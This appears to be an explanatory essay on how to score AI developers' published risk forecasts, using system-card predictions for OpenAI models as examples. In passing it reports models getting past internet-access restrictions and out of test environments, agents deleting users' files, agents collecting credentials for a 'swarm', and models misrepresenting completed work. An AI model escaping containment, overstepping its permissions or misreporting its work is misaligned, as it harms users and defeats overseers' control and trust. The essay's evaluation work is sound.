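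OpenAI could not fairly check the forecasts it had published for GPT-5.5, because it had since changed its simulation method too much. It promised to make such checks a priority. A developer can improve its method without losing the track record if it runs the old method alongside the new one for one more release.

### Surprises in the same direction

A good method should sometimes overestimate danger and sometimes underestimate it. If models keep turning out more dangerous than their developers expected, something in the method is probably causing it, even if each surprise has its own explanation. Suppose a company tests its containment in ten separate settings and estimates a 5% chance of failure in each. If the estimates are right and the failures are independent, containment will fail in three or more settings only about 1% of the time.

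OpenAI's models got past restrictions on internet access in the spring, in July and again on 20 September, and Anthropic's models reached outside systems as well. Neither company had published a probability for these events, so nobody can do the same calculation for them. The incidents also have causes in common, such as training that rewards persistence, which makes them weaker evidence than the same number of unrelated failures. They are still a reason for a developer to raise its estimate of the chance that the next model will get out of its test environment, even if it has fixed the latest hole.

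### Warnings that didn't come true

A fair score must also include the warnings that did not come true, which are much harder to find. Suppose developers publish 200 warnings and ten come true, and journalists write about those ten but only ten of the other 190. A reader who relies on the news would think that half of all warnings come true, when the real figure is 5%.

The GPT-5.6 card contains other predictions that almost nobody discussed. OpenAI expected sexual content that breaks its rules to rise by 40%, from 0.05% to 0.07% of ChatGPT turns. It also expected Sol to misrepresent completed work in ChatGPT about 30% less often than GPT-5.5. Either forecast could have been wrong without making the news. Checking only the warning about overstepping, because users later lost files, may make the card look more accurate than it was. The remedy is to list every prediction in a document, including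 the reassuring ones, before the results are known, and then score them all.

Some warnings can't be scored because they don't specify clearly enough what would fulfil them. OpenAI reserves severity level 4 for actions that belong to a broader misaligned plan, and hadn't observed any from Sol when it published the card. Agents that abandon their tasks to collect credentials for a "swarm" might have such a plan, or might only be cheating elaborately on a test. Unless OpenAI decides in advance how to classify such behaviour, the same event could be counted as fulfilling the warning or as leaving it as yet unfulfilled.

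A predicted harm may also not happen because people acted on the warning. If the company in the coding example builds its deletion delay and no customer loses data, that does not make the entry a false alarm. This is why the entry gives one likelihood without the delay and another with it. The company can score the likelihood with the delay against actual losses, and use the deletions that the delay stopped to judge whether the likelihood without it was reasonable.
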